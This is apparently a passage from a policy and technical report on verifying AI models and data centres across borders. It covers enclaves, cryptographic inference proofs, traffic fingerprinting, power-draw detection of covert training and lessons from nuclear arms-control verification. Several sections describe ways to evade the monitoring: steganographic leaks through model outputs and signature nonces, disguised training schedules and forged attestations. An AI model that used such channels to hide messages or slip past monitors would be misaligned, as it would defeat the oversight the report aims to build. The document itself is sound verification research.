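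For a closed model, the machine that re-runs the work could be inside the operator's data centre. The draft design *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* places at least three small clusters there, cut off from outside networks. The developer's side trusts one, the foreign government trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster repeats the sampled work, and a result leaves only if it matches across all of them. The weights stay in the building, and nobody has to trust a chip supplied by the other side.

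A fast GPU in A's cluster could still come from an untrusted company. A small, simple device that A does trust would send the GPU the question but not the operator's answer, then compare the two answers itself, so the GPU couldn't easily fake a match. The design still depends on guards and inspections, because someone could tamper with the clusters or use them to smuggle out weights. A's cluster could also leak one bit each time it was made to disagree with the others, so the two sides would have to limit the number of unexplained faults.

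*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things that still need to be built. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI models in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

An enclave on the operator's premises would be easier to arrange. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, divide a model into blocks of layers. While the model runs on ordinary GPUs, the operator saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later picks a block, and an enclave reruns only that block and checks that the results match, within a tolerance for rounding. A processor's enclave can therefore check a model much too large to fit inside it, and the customer never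 sees the weights. But the design's threat model excludes attacks on enclaves. If C's agents can forge attestations with a $159 device, they can also forge the report that the block passed.

### Proof without a trusted machine

A cryptographic proof removes the need for a second machine that holds the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights much as a hash does. For each answer, it then proves that weights *W* matching the commitment satisfy

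*y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *x* is the prompt, *r* is the random seed, *y* is the answer and F is the model's calculation. A checks the proof on an ordinary computer. If the developer had added a hidden instruction to the prompt or used different weights, the proof would fail. In a zero-knowledge proof, A also learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. Researchers have applied the same idea to nuclear warheads.

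Checking a proof can take far less work than repeating the calculation. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers *v* and tests whether *A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*. For tables with *n* rows and columns, this takes about 3*n*² multiplications, compared with *n*³ for repeating the original multiplication, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail. Proofs for language models use more elaborate random tests of this kind to cover every step of the model's calculation.

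Producing the proof is much harder, though the time it takes has fallen quickly. In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. It also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles the 400.7-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, about twelve times the size of the models Solberg tested. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found, using GPT-2 Large, that proofs remain slow without a GPU even for tiny models.

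| System | Model | Hardware | Time to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 Large | 32 processor threads | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama, 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 GPU | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |

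Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. Solberg puts the price at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, so proofs for A's 400 questions would cost about $26 and take a little over ten hours on one GPU, even if each question and its answer together filled 4,096 tokens. At the same rate, a proof for a long agent run of 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for one attempt at The Last Ones, would take 26 days. Agents also often work with texts much longer than 4,096 tokens, which take more time per token to prove.

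Because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, each reveals a little about the model, and about 19,000 would be enough to reconstruct the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system for published models. FlashProve hides the weights and produces smaller proofs, about 18.8 megabytes per request compared with 135 for Sable. By default, it proves only one token, the model's most likely next word, which would be enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. For written answers, an optional setting checks every token by a looser standard, but FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and someone could cut an answer short without invalidating the proof.

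*FlashProve-Next* (2026) is aimed at commercial APIs. It also keeps the weights hidden, and it saves work by never reading the parts of a mixture-of-experts model that a token doesn't use. It needs at least 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or about 12.8 terabytes for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick.

All these proofs concern a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because the proof systems can't easily handle a GPU's rounding. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models still scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. Unless the developer also serves the whole-number version to customers, A would have proof about a slightly different model from the one customers use.

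*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a compromise between proof and recomputation. The operator commits to every intermediate number and reveals only a few randomly chosen paths through the network for checking. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. But checking only a few paths can miss a small alteration, and the customer sees the weights along those paths.

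### Choosing a check

| Check | What A has to trust | Who sees the secrets | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical test | Its reference answers, and that the operator hasn't recognised it | The operator sees the questions | Under $1 per audit |
| Recomputation | The machine that repeats the work | The operator sees the questions, and the trusted machine holds both questions and weights | Up to the cost of the original run, or much less with sampling |
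| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography and its own checking software | The operator sees the questions, and A may learn about the weights unless the proof is zero-knowledge | 41 to 50 times the original computing time with Sable |

For a closed model, a zero-knowledge proof is the best protection against a false score, because neither the chip company nor the host state can forge the proof. It is also the hardest to obtain, since the developer has to build a version of its model that uses only whole numbers and agree to prove each answer. Recomputation is more practical for published models and for developers that will accept a shared cluster. A statistical test needs nobody's permission, so A can run one whatever other checks it uses.

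None of these three methods hides A's questions from an operator that runs the model on ordinary servers. A still needs an enclave for that. If the answers and a proof were both produced inside the enclave, a breach would expose the questions but wouldn't let anyone forge the score. After the test, the developer could attach proofs to a sample of its public answers, and A could check them against the same commitment to the weights to see whether its citizens were getting the model that had answered the 400 questions.

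## Monitoring a foreign data centre with sensors, network taps and inspectors

A proof or a signed score covers only the work that the developer declares. Suppose the American developer promises country A that it won't train a more powerful model in its Malaysian data centre until A has tested the current one. A could ask its 400 questions, get a trustworthy score and still not know whether other servers in the building were training the more powerful model. To find out, A would have to monitor the data centre for months, with the consent of the operator and probably of Malaysia too.

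### Declarations and chip counts

Monitoring starts with the operator declaring how many chips it has, where they are and what work they did. The chip count limits how much computing the site can do. A site with 10,000 AI chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared work accounts for 6.5 million, A can ask about the other 700,000, which is equivalent to about 970 chips running nonstop. Some of those hours will have gone to repairs and idle time, so A also needs evidence that the chips really were idle.

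The operator could understate its chip count. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, using inspections, cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. This should be feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Chips already sold are much harder to trace.

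### What an inspector can learn in a server room

An inspector can count servers, compare serial numbers with the declaration, follow cables and check seals. Baker and colleagues also suggest installing tamper-evident cameras and visiting during construction to look for hidden rooms. The operator's staff would accompany the inspectors throughout, as escorts do in nuclear inspections.

An inspector can't see which model a server is running. A rack training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. The operator could display a list of current jobs, but the operator's own software would produce it. Surprise visits are less useful for detecting jobs than for detecting heavy equipment, because an operator can stop a job much faster than it can move a server.

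Inspectors can be most confident about machines that are off. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that, as a last resort, states could power off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The owners would lose all the income from those chips. If the machines stay on, inspectors are probably most useful for installing and checking equipment that keeps working after they leave.

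### Fingerprinting the traffic

A design from June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would record everything that enters or leaves a cluster over its network without letting A read it. Its main component is a gateway on every link to the outside world. An answer to a customer would go through four steps:

1. **Capture.** The cluster has no outside connection except through the gateway, which normally handles the traffic before the operator encrypts it for the internet.
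2. **Scrub.** Each packet of data has technical fields, such as port numbers, in which the operator could hide a message. The gateway overwrites them with random values. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a code.
3. **Fingerprint.** A processor hashes the contents of a group of packets. Only the hashes go to A, and the operator keeps the full contents.
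4. **Challenge.** Later, A chooses some of the hashes for recomputation in a closed-off cluster, which should produce the same hashes.

The operator fears that the hash processor will send A more than hashes, and A fears that the operator's equipment will alter the hashes. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, give the operator a copy of everything on the line to A. The hash processor, which A relies on, gets a copy of what leaves the operator's timing device on the same line. Because each side can check the other's equipment, they don't have to trust the same processor.

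The random values need similar care, because whoever chose them could use them to send a message. Each side's device picks a number, *a* or *b*, and commits to it before seeing the other. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway uses

*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*

where ⊕ compares the numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. If at least one side chose at random, *r* is random too.

A could try to discover the contents by hashing likely texts and looking for a match. If each hash covered a single token, A would have to try only about 200,000 possibilities. Hashing 100 packets together removes this problem.

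The operator of a 100,000-GPU cluster would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The gateway is still only a design. Its designers expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Because recomputation checks tolerate rounding differences, the operator can choose some words to carry a hidden message, at a rate of about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable could nearly eliminate this leak.

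The gateway also records only what crosses the boundary. An undeclared model serving outside customers would produce traffic that the operator couldn't explain. A hidden training run could produce almost no outside traffic until someone transferred the finished model out. To detect the run earlier, A would need taps between the servers or other evidence.

### Reading the power supply

During the training of a large model, the chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, usually has no such regular pattern. Three studies from autumn 2026 tested whether an outsider could use electrical measurements to distinguish training from inference.

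Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and trained software to sort five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used one H200 but recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it. With that method, A doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, metered the supply to a whole site but had to simulate the data centre.

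| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Kimpson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | One H200 | One H200 | Simulated data centre |
| Workloads | 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks | One small language model, idle time and non-AI tasks | Training, fine-tuning and inference |
| Undisguised training | 97% accuracy across the three classes | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged | At least 96% detected |
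| False alarms | Part of the 3% of recordings misclassified | One in 8.8 hours of permitted work | 1% of five-minute periods |
| Disguised training | At least 99% detected for three of four methods, and 48–88% for the fourth | At least 99.9% flagged for all five methods | At least 87% of runs detected within a day, even with the strongest method |

Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest case to at least 98% by adding a rule. They set the rule to cause no false alarms on their own recordings, so its performance elsewhere is less certain. Disguise reduced training speed by 28–69% in their tests. The strongest disguise in the simulated data centre didn't slow training, but in a small experiment the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same quality.

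Kimpson's false-alarm figure looks better than it is, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. If the operator secretly trains a model while A is recording the permitted work, his monitor can also treat training as normal and fail to flag it. A should therefore witness the recording, and later check that the monitor still flags known examples of training, including ones that closely resemble permitted work. Recordings from a single day aren't enough, because in one check they led the monitor to flag 29% of the same permitted work on other days.

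The site-level method has to follow a rhythm that drifts as chips heat up or slow down. Kimpson and colleagues divide each five-minute recording into *N* = 36 overlapping frames and calculate *L*(*k*, *j*), how far frequency *k* stands out in frame *j*. They then look for the sequence of frequencies with the highest score:

*V* = (1/*N*) × [Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁|]

The second sum penalises jumps from one frame to the next, so a steady or slowly drifting beat scores high and random variation scores low. A meter that takes two readings a second can be enough.

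### False alarms at a large site

A 30-day month has 8,640 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about 86 false alarms a month from a single site meter. Inspectors could hardly investigate them all. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over each day, which reduced false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days, or roughly one every 22 months.

The drawback is a delay in detection. The test detected 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour and 87% within a day. A large training run lasts weeks or months, so a day's delay hardly matters. But the test would have missed nearly all the remaining runs, however long the meter ran.

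Putting a monitor on every GPU would produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. At a rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours per GPU, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 820,000 a month. A single alarm is too little data to estimate the true rate well, but even a rate a thousand times lower would produce 820 a month.

Some alarms would come from a real rhythm in power use with an innocent cause, such as a large batch of model evaluations or a chip's own power management. A site may also install batteries to protect the grid from sudden swings in demand. These can smooth away the signal, so A would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

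### How much work could remain hidden

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work is running than how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy an Nvidia A100 used per operation varied about 25-fold with the number format and the data. An operator could therefore do its declared work in a way that uses less energy, and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

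Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can't exceed the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = *h* × (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) / *r*ₕ + *b*

time limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

Here *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the most and least energy that a declared operation might use, and *r*ₕ is the least that a hidden one might use. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about idle power, and *γ* is how much faster the chip runs hidden work that uses a simpler number format. On the A100, both limits equal 1.16 when *h* = 0.42, so a power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's normal capacity.

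That is the worst case, but a schedule designed to evade the meter still hid at least 41%. The limit falls to 5.9% if A can also re-run the declared work and the operator accepts further restrictions. If the same figure held for a site with 10,000 chips, up to 590 chips' worth of work could go unnoticed.

### Combining six layers

No single tool covers everything, so Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers in 2025. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to reveal a violation on its own.

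| Layer | What it could provide | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Some versions are common, but severe security problems remain |
| Network taps | Records of data moving between chips | Some could fit existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Estimates of total work from power and other measurements | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
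| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to implement, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts or accidental disclosures | Simple, with precedents, but effectiveness is unclear |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's help | In use for other agreements, but effectiveness is unclear |

The layers can strengthen one another. An operator that wanted to tamper with a meter would need accomplices, any of whom might reveal the tampering. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, so a large project would be hard to keep secret, although automation may reduce the number of people who need to know.

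Baker and colleagues judged that operators could probably get around the three technical layers until research made substantial progress. The 2026 power studies are a start, but they cover only single GPUs and a simulation. A government starting now would have to rely mainly on people, which would be hardest where the host state punishes staff who talk to foreigners.

### Espionage, cost and undeclared machines

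Operators can reasonably object that monitoring equipment can also be used for spying. Researchers have recovered details of a model's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions. Baker and colleagues recommend monitoring devices with simple, published designs that both sides have examined. The operator could take apart a random sample of the devices and keep the rest off the internet. A site-wide meter that takes a few readings a second should reveal much less about a model than a probe that samples each GPU millions of times a second.

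These safeguards may not satisfy a state that uses AI chips for military work. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. An agreement could exempt those sites, but then a government could move the forbidden work there.

Cost is a weaker objection. Precise monitoring might require a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper, if A could accept larger errors. The alternative, replacing chips whose built-in security is flawed, could cost far more. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

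Undeclared machines are the hardest problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

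Tracking new chips from the factory would stop the number of untracked chips from growing, and whistleblowers or intelligence agencies might find some of the existing hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect detection to become unworkable as developers need fewer chips to build a dangerous model.

Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, whereas running it takes only a few. Country A therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a secret site that is training a successor to the model it tested, unless the developer spreads the work over many small sites. It is very unlikely to find a finished, untested model running on a few servers in an office building.

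## What arms-control verification offers and where the comparison fails

Governments have long had to consider whether to trust equipment on a rival's soil. By 1988, Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had spent nearly two decades working on seismic stations that could be placed inside the Soviet Union to detect underground nuclear tests. The United States wanted recordings that the Soviets couldn't fake, and the Soviets wanted to be sure that the stations sent nothing but seismic data. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the Soviet Union initially viewed inspections without disarmament as "tantamount to espionage".

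### A message the host can read but not forge

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, described treaty verification as involving a monitor, which wants the data, and a host, which controls the ground and the transmission line. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), he assumed that the sensors worked and considered how the host could cheat using only the data. It could forge a reading, alter one, or replay a recording from a quiet day during a bomb test. Encrypting everything would prevent this, but then the host couldn't tell whether the station was also reporting on nearby military traffic.

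Sandia's solution was "authentication without secrecy", which works in four steps:

1. The station adds an agreed marker to each reading, such as a row of zeros.
2. It encrypts the reading and the marker together, using a secret key inside the sealed equipment.
3. The host decrypts the message with a second key, confirms that it contains only the expected reading, and forwards the encrypted version.
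4. The monitor decrypts it too and checks that the marker is there.

The second key can only decrypt, so the host can read every message but can't write one. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a random message from the host would pass as genuine once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. Older encryption uses the same key for encrypting and decrypting, so the host could have the key only after each message had been sent, and had to trust the monitor until then.

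### The channel inside the signature

Simmons also found a way for the monitor to cheat. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys, and messages made with either one decrypt correctly with the host's key, so the host sees the reading it expects. The monitor can also work out which key the station used, which gives it one extra bit of information. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. It slightly weakens the protection against forgery, because twice as many messages are now acceptable, so a random guess succeeds once in 32,768 attempts.

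*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a 1978 plan for letting the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Under the plan, which *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (Schmeh, 2018) also describes, trucks would shuttle 100 missiles and many dummy loads between the silos, and a sealed unit at each silo would report "missile" or "no missile" through a cryptographic module of Soviet design. Simmons realised that the module could hide the silo's location in its answers, since ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

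The National Security Agency thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States dropped the shuttle plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost. Some details of his account are doubtful, though the mathematics doesn't depend on them. One of Schmeh's readers pointed out that the SALT II treaty didn't require a cut in Minuteman missiles, so Simmons may have been thinking of the later MX missile.

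Modern digital signatures can hide much more than one bit. Simmons demonstrated this with a scheme by Taher ElGamal, a relative of the signatures that many chips use today. Everyone knows a prime number *p* and a base *w*. The signer keeps a secret number *u* and publishes *k* = *w*ᵘ mod *p*, where "mod" means the remainder after division. To sign a message *m*, it picks a random number *r*, calculates *x* = *w*ʳ mod *p*, and finds the *y* for which

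*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*), and anyone can check it by confirming that *k*ˣ*x*ʸ = *w*ᵐ (mod *p*). A cheating signer uses a hidden message in place of the random *r*. The check still works, and a partner who knows *u* can recover the hidden message:

*r* = (*m* − *ux*) / *y* (mod *p* − 1)

For example, let *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 3, so that *k* = 10. The station signs the reading 8 and hides the number 7 in the signature. It gets *x* = 5⁷ mod 23 = 17 and *y* = 19. Both sides of the host's check come to 16, as they would for an ordinary signature. The partner calculates 8 − 3 × 17 = −43, which is 1 (mod 22), and divides by 19 to get 7, because 19 × 7 = 133 is also 1 (mod 22).

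This matters for attestation because the main chip vendors sign with an elliptic-curve version of the same idea, which needs a new random number for each signature. One signature could hide about 256 bits, the size of a strong encryption key. A rigged chip could therefore use a normal-looking attestation to leak the key that protects country A's questions, and only someone who knew the chip's signing key could extract the leaked key. Nothing suggests that a vendor has done this. The channel is much too narrow to steal a model's weights, since a 744-gigabyte model would need about 23 billion signatures. Cryptographers have designed signatures that close the channel by having the other side help choose the random number, but commercial attestation doesn't normally use them.

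### Host and monitor in an AI test

| Role | Seismic station | Test of a closed model in an enclave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants a result it can trust | United States | Country A |
| Has secrets to protect | Soviet Union | The developer (its weights) and A (its questions) |
| Controls the site and the line | Soviet Union | The operator and country C |
| Supplies the sensor and its key | United States | The hardware vendor in B |
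| Could use a hidden channel | United States | A, through its scoring program, or the vendor, through its chip |

The fourth row is the least favourable to A. At Sandia's stations, the monitor would have supplied the equipment that produced the evidence, whereas A has to rely on a chip company in B. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) uses "authentication" to mean both confidence that the equipment reports accurately and confidence that the data came from that equipment, at the right time and unaltered. Attestation mainly gives A the second kind.

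By 1988 Simmons had partly solved this by linking two or more authentication channels, so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. Nobody could forge data undetected unless every party colluded, and an outside arbiter could also check the data. A could ask to do something similar by attaching its own signing device to the enclave's output, next to the vendor's. The operator then couldn't alter the score on its way out, even with a stolen vendor key. But A's device would sign any output from the enclave, including a false report from the chip about which model had run.

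### Signed data from 89 countries

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Its monitoring network is already operating. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force, lists 293 certified stations out of 321 planned across 89 countries. Under Article IV of the treaty, reprinted in CTBTO (2023), the host states own and operate the stations, so each government runs equipment that would help to expose its own tests.

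Signatures make this less risky. The *CD1.1 User Manual* from Güralp, a maker of seismic instruments, describes a hardware device that holds the private key and signs a hash of each block of data. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software* (Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, 2019) reports that the organisation's own signing software ran at more than 100 sites. By then the network had to replace its 1999 signature method, because researchers had found weaknesses in the hash function and the keys had become too short. The manufacturer of the preferred signing device had also discontinued it. A replacement cost €56, while the old one had cost more than €1,000.

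A signature is only as trustworthy as the system that certifies its key. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how a global monitoring body certified its keys. The paper doesn't name the body, but it closely resembles the test-ban network. Several operators had to request the same certificate before the central server would issue it, and no one could work alone on a critical component. Some underground detectors couldn't produce a standard certificate request, so observers at the site checked the new public key and submitted it themselves. For a commercial AI chip, a single company handles the whole certification process.

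The network also guards against falsified data in a way that signatures can't. All member states can see all the data, and a sizeable explosion shakes stations in many countries at once, so a host's falsified recording would conflict with its neighbours' recordings. By contrast, A's 400 answers come from one machine, and nobody else has an independent record to compare them with.

Missing data is harder to interpret than forged data. In 2025 the network's communications links were available 96.6% of the time, against a target of 99.5%, mostly because of long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites. A host could use such an outage to conceal a test, but losing one station seldom stops the network from detecting it. In an AI data centre, A would have to agree in advance how many hours of missing records to tolerate. It would also need C's consent to maintain its equipment there, and even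 the test-ban organisation has agreements in force with only 42 of its 89 host states.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing its design

Warhead inspection is a closer parallel to testing a closed model than seismic monitoring is, because a nuclear warhead's design, unlike seismic recordings, can't be open to everyone. An inspector could identify the warhead in a container from its radiation, but a detailed reading would also reveal how it was built.

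Researchers have developed two main methods for verifying warheads. An attribute test checks a few agreed properties, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is of weapons quality, and whether there is more than a set amount. A template test compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead. The attribute test could pass a crude object with the right plutonium in it, while the template test requires a reference that everyone accepts as genuine. For AI, checking whether a model scores above 60% on A's questions is an attribute test, and comparing the hash of the tested model with that of the deployed one is a template test.

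Both methods need an information barrier, a device that hides the detailed readings and shows only a green or red light. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such devices in the Trilateral Initiative, so that the agency could check plutonium from dismantled weapons. At Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors a system that tested six attributes. The technical work went well, but the three parties never put a system into use.

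Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain couldn't legally share its designs, so they used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played hosts from a fictional nuclear state and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They later swapped roles. The two countries also jointly designed an information barrier and kept it simple enough for both to examine.

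Joint design doesn't settle who builds the device that goes next to the warhead. The hosts will suspect a hidden recorder if the inspectors build it, and the inspectors will suspect that it's rigged to show a green light whatever it measures if the hosts do. The inspectors also can't take the device home to examine it after the measurement, because it has been exposed to secret data.

One common proposal is random selection. Suppose the hosts build ten identical devices, and the inspectors choose one to use and three others to take apart. If the hosts have rigged two of the ten, the chance that the inspectors use a rigged device and open only honest ones is

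2/10 × (8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7) ≈ 13%

Rigging one device or three gives the hosts a slightly lower chance of success. Opening more devices would reduce it further.

Random selection helps only if an inspector can recognise a rigged device. *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early home computers. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and its designers could hardly have planned to sabotage a disarmament inspection decades later. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so even if A opened random GPUs from a shipment, it would have little hope of finding a well-hidden change. A small device that compares hashes or adds up a score could perhaps use an old or very simple processor, but the model itself can't run on one.

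### A proof made of neutrons

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid recording the secret. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a row of detectors, which count how many arrive at each point. The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so storing the count requires no electronics. Before the inspection, the hosts secretly load each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total.

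Suppose that number is 1,000 and there are three detectors:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret starting count | 700 | 450 | 200 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 300 | 550 | 800 |
| Total the inspectors see | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added by a fake | 300 | 650 | 800 |
| Total the inspectors see | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspectors get three counts of 1,000 and learn nothing about its shape. The fake lets 100 more neutrons through in the middle. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about √1,000, or 32, so the difference would be hard to explain as chance.

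The hosts could try to make the fake pass by lowering the second starting count to 350. To prevent this, the inspectors have the hosts prepare two sets of detectors, then toss a coin to decide which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. If the doctored set goes with the reference, its middle detector shows 900. The hosts have a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance over ten rounds.

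The starting counts have to vary randomly too. If the hosts loaded exactly 700 each time, only the 300 neutrons from the warhead would vary, by about 17. Inspectors could then repeat the measurement and work out the secret 300 from that variation. If the starting count instead varies as a neutron count averaging 700 would, the total varies by 32 whatever the warhead contributes.

The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations. Two years later, *A Physical Zero-Knowledge Object-Comparison System for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe and colleagues) reported an experiment with real neutrons and bubble detectors, using arrangements of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes. The method could show whether two hidden arrangements matched without revealing either one. Nobody has published a test on an actual warhead.

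The protocol can show only that two objects match, so if the reference is a fake, identical fakes will pass. An honest mistake by the hosts, such as placing the warhead at a slight angle, can also reveal part of its design. Hashes make the comparison much easier for AI models, but A also has to establish that the hashed file produced the answers. This is hardly an issue with a warhead, because the neutrons pass through the object being inspected.

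### Seals, cameras and inspectors

IAEA inspectors put seals on containers of nuclear material and cameras in the rooms where states keep it. The agency's traditional metal seal has unique marks inside its cap, and staff photograph them before use and check them against the photograph when the seal comes back. Modern cameras digitally sign their images. With these methods, the agency can tell whether anyone has opened or moved something, as long as the host leaves the equipment in place. Iran stopped handing over some of its recordings in 2021 and removed 27 cameras in June 2022. The agency could see at once that cooperation had ended, but it couldn't reconstruct what had happened in the meantime. C could do the same to A's meters, and losing months of records would matter more in a field that moves as fast as AI.

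Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Magna, Utah, to check what left the gates. The START treaties added limits on long-range weapons. New START, which expired in February 2026, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under covers that hid their shape. They used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects the host declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

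Arms-control treaties have made extensive use of counting, sealing and watching gates, which correspond best to tracking chips. The methods closest to running a secret test on a secret model have been used only in laboratories and exercises. No treaty has yet required inspectors to authenticate a warhead through an information barrier.

### Where AI differs

A destroyed missile can't be used again, and building another takes a factory. A model with 744 gigabytes of weights fits on a single hard drive, and copying it leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors could watch a developer delete the file and learn nothing about other copies. They can still count chips, which helps verify limits on training, but a limit on who may hold a finished model would have no obvious equivalent of the supervised missile destruction under the INF treaty.

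Nuclear inspectors also have more time. Under the test-ban treaty, a state can request an on-site inspection, and at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must approve it within 96 hours. The team has to arrive within six days of the request and can stay for up to 130 days with an extension. This is fast enough because an underground explosion leaves fractured rock and radioactive gas. A developer can swap a model in minutes and restore the original before inspectors could set out. A therefore has to arrange for evidence in advance, such as signed hourly records of which weights were running, because the swap may leave no trace on the machine.

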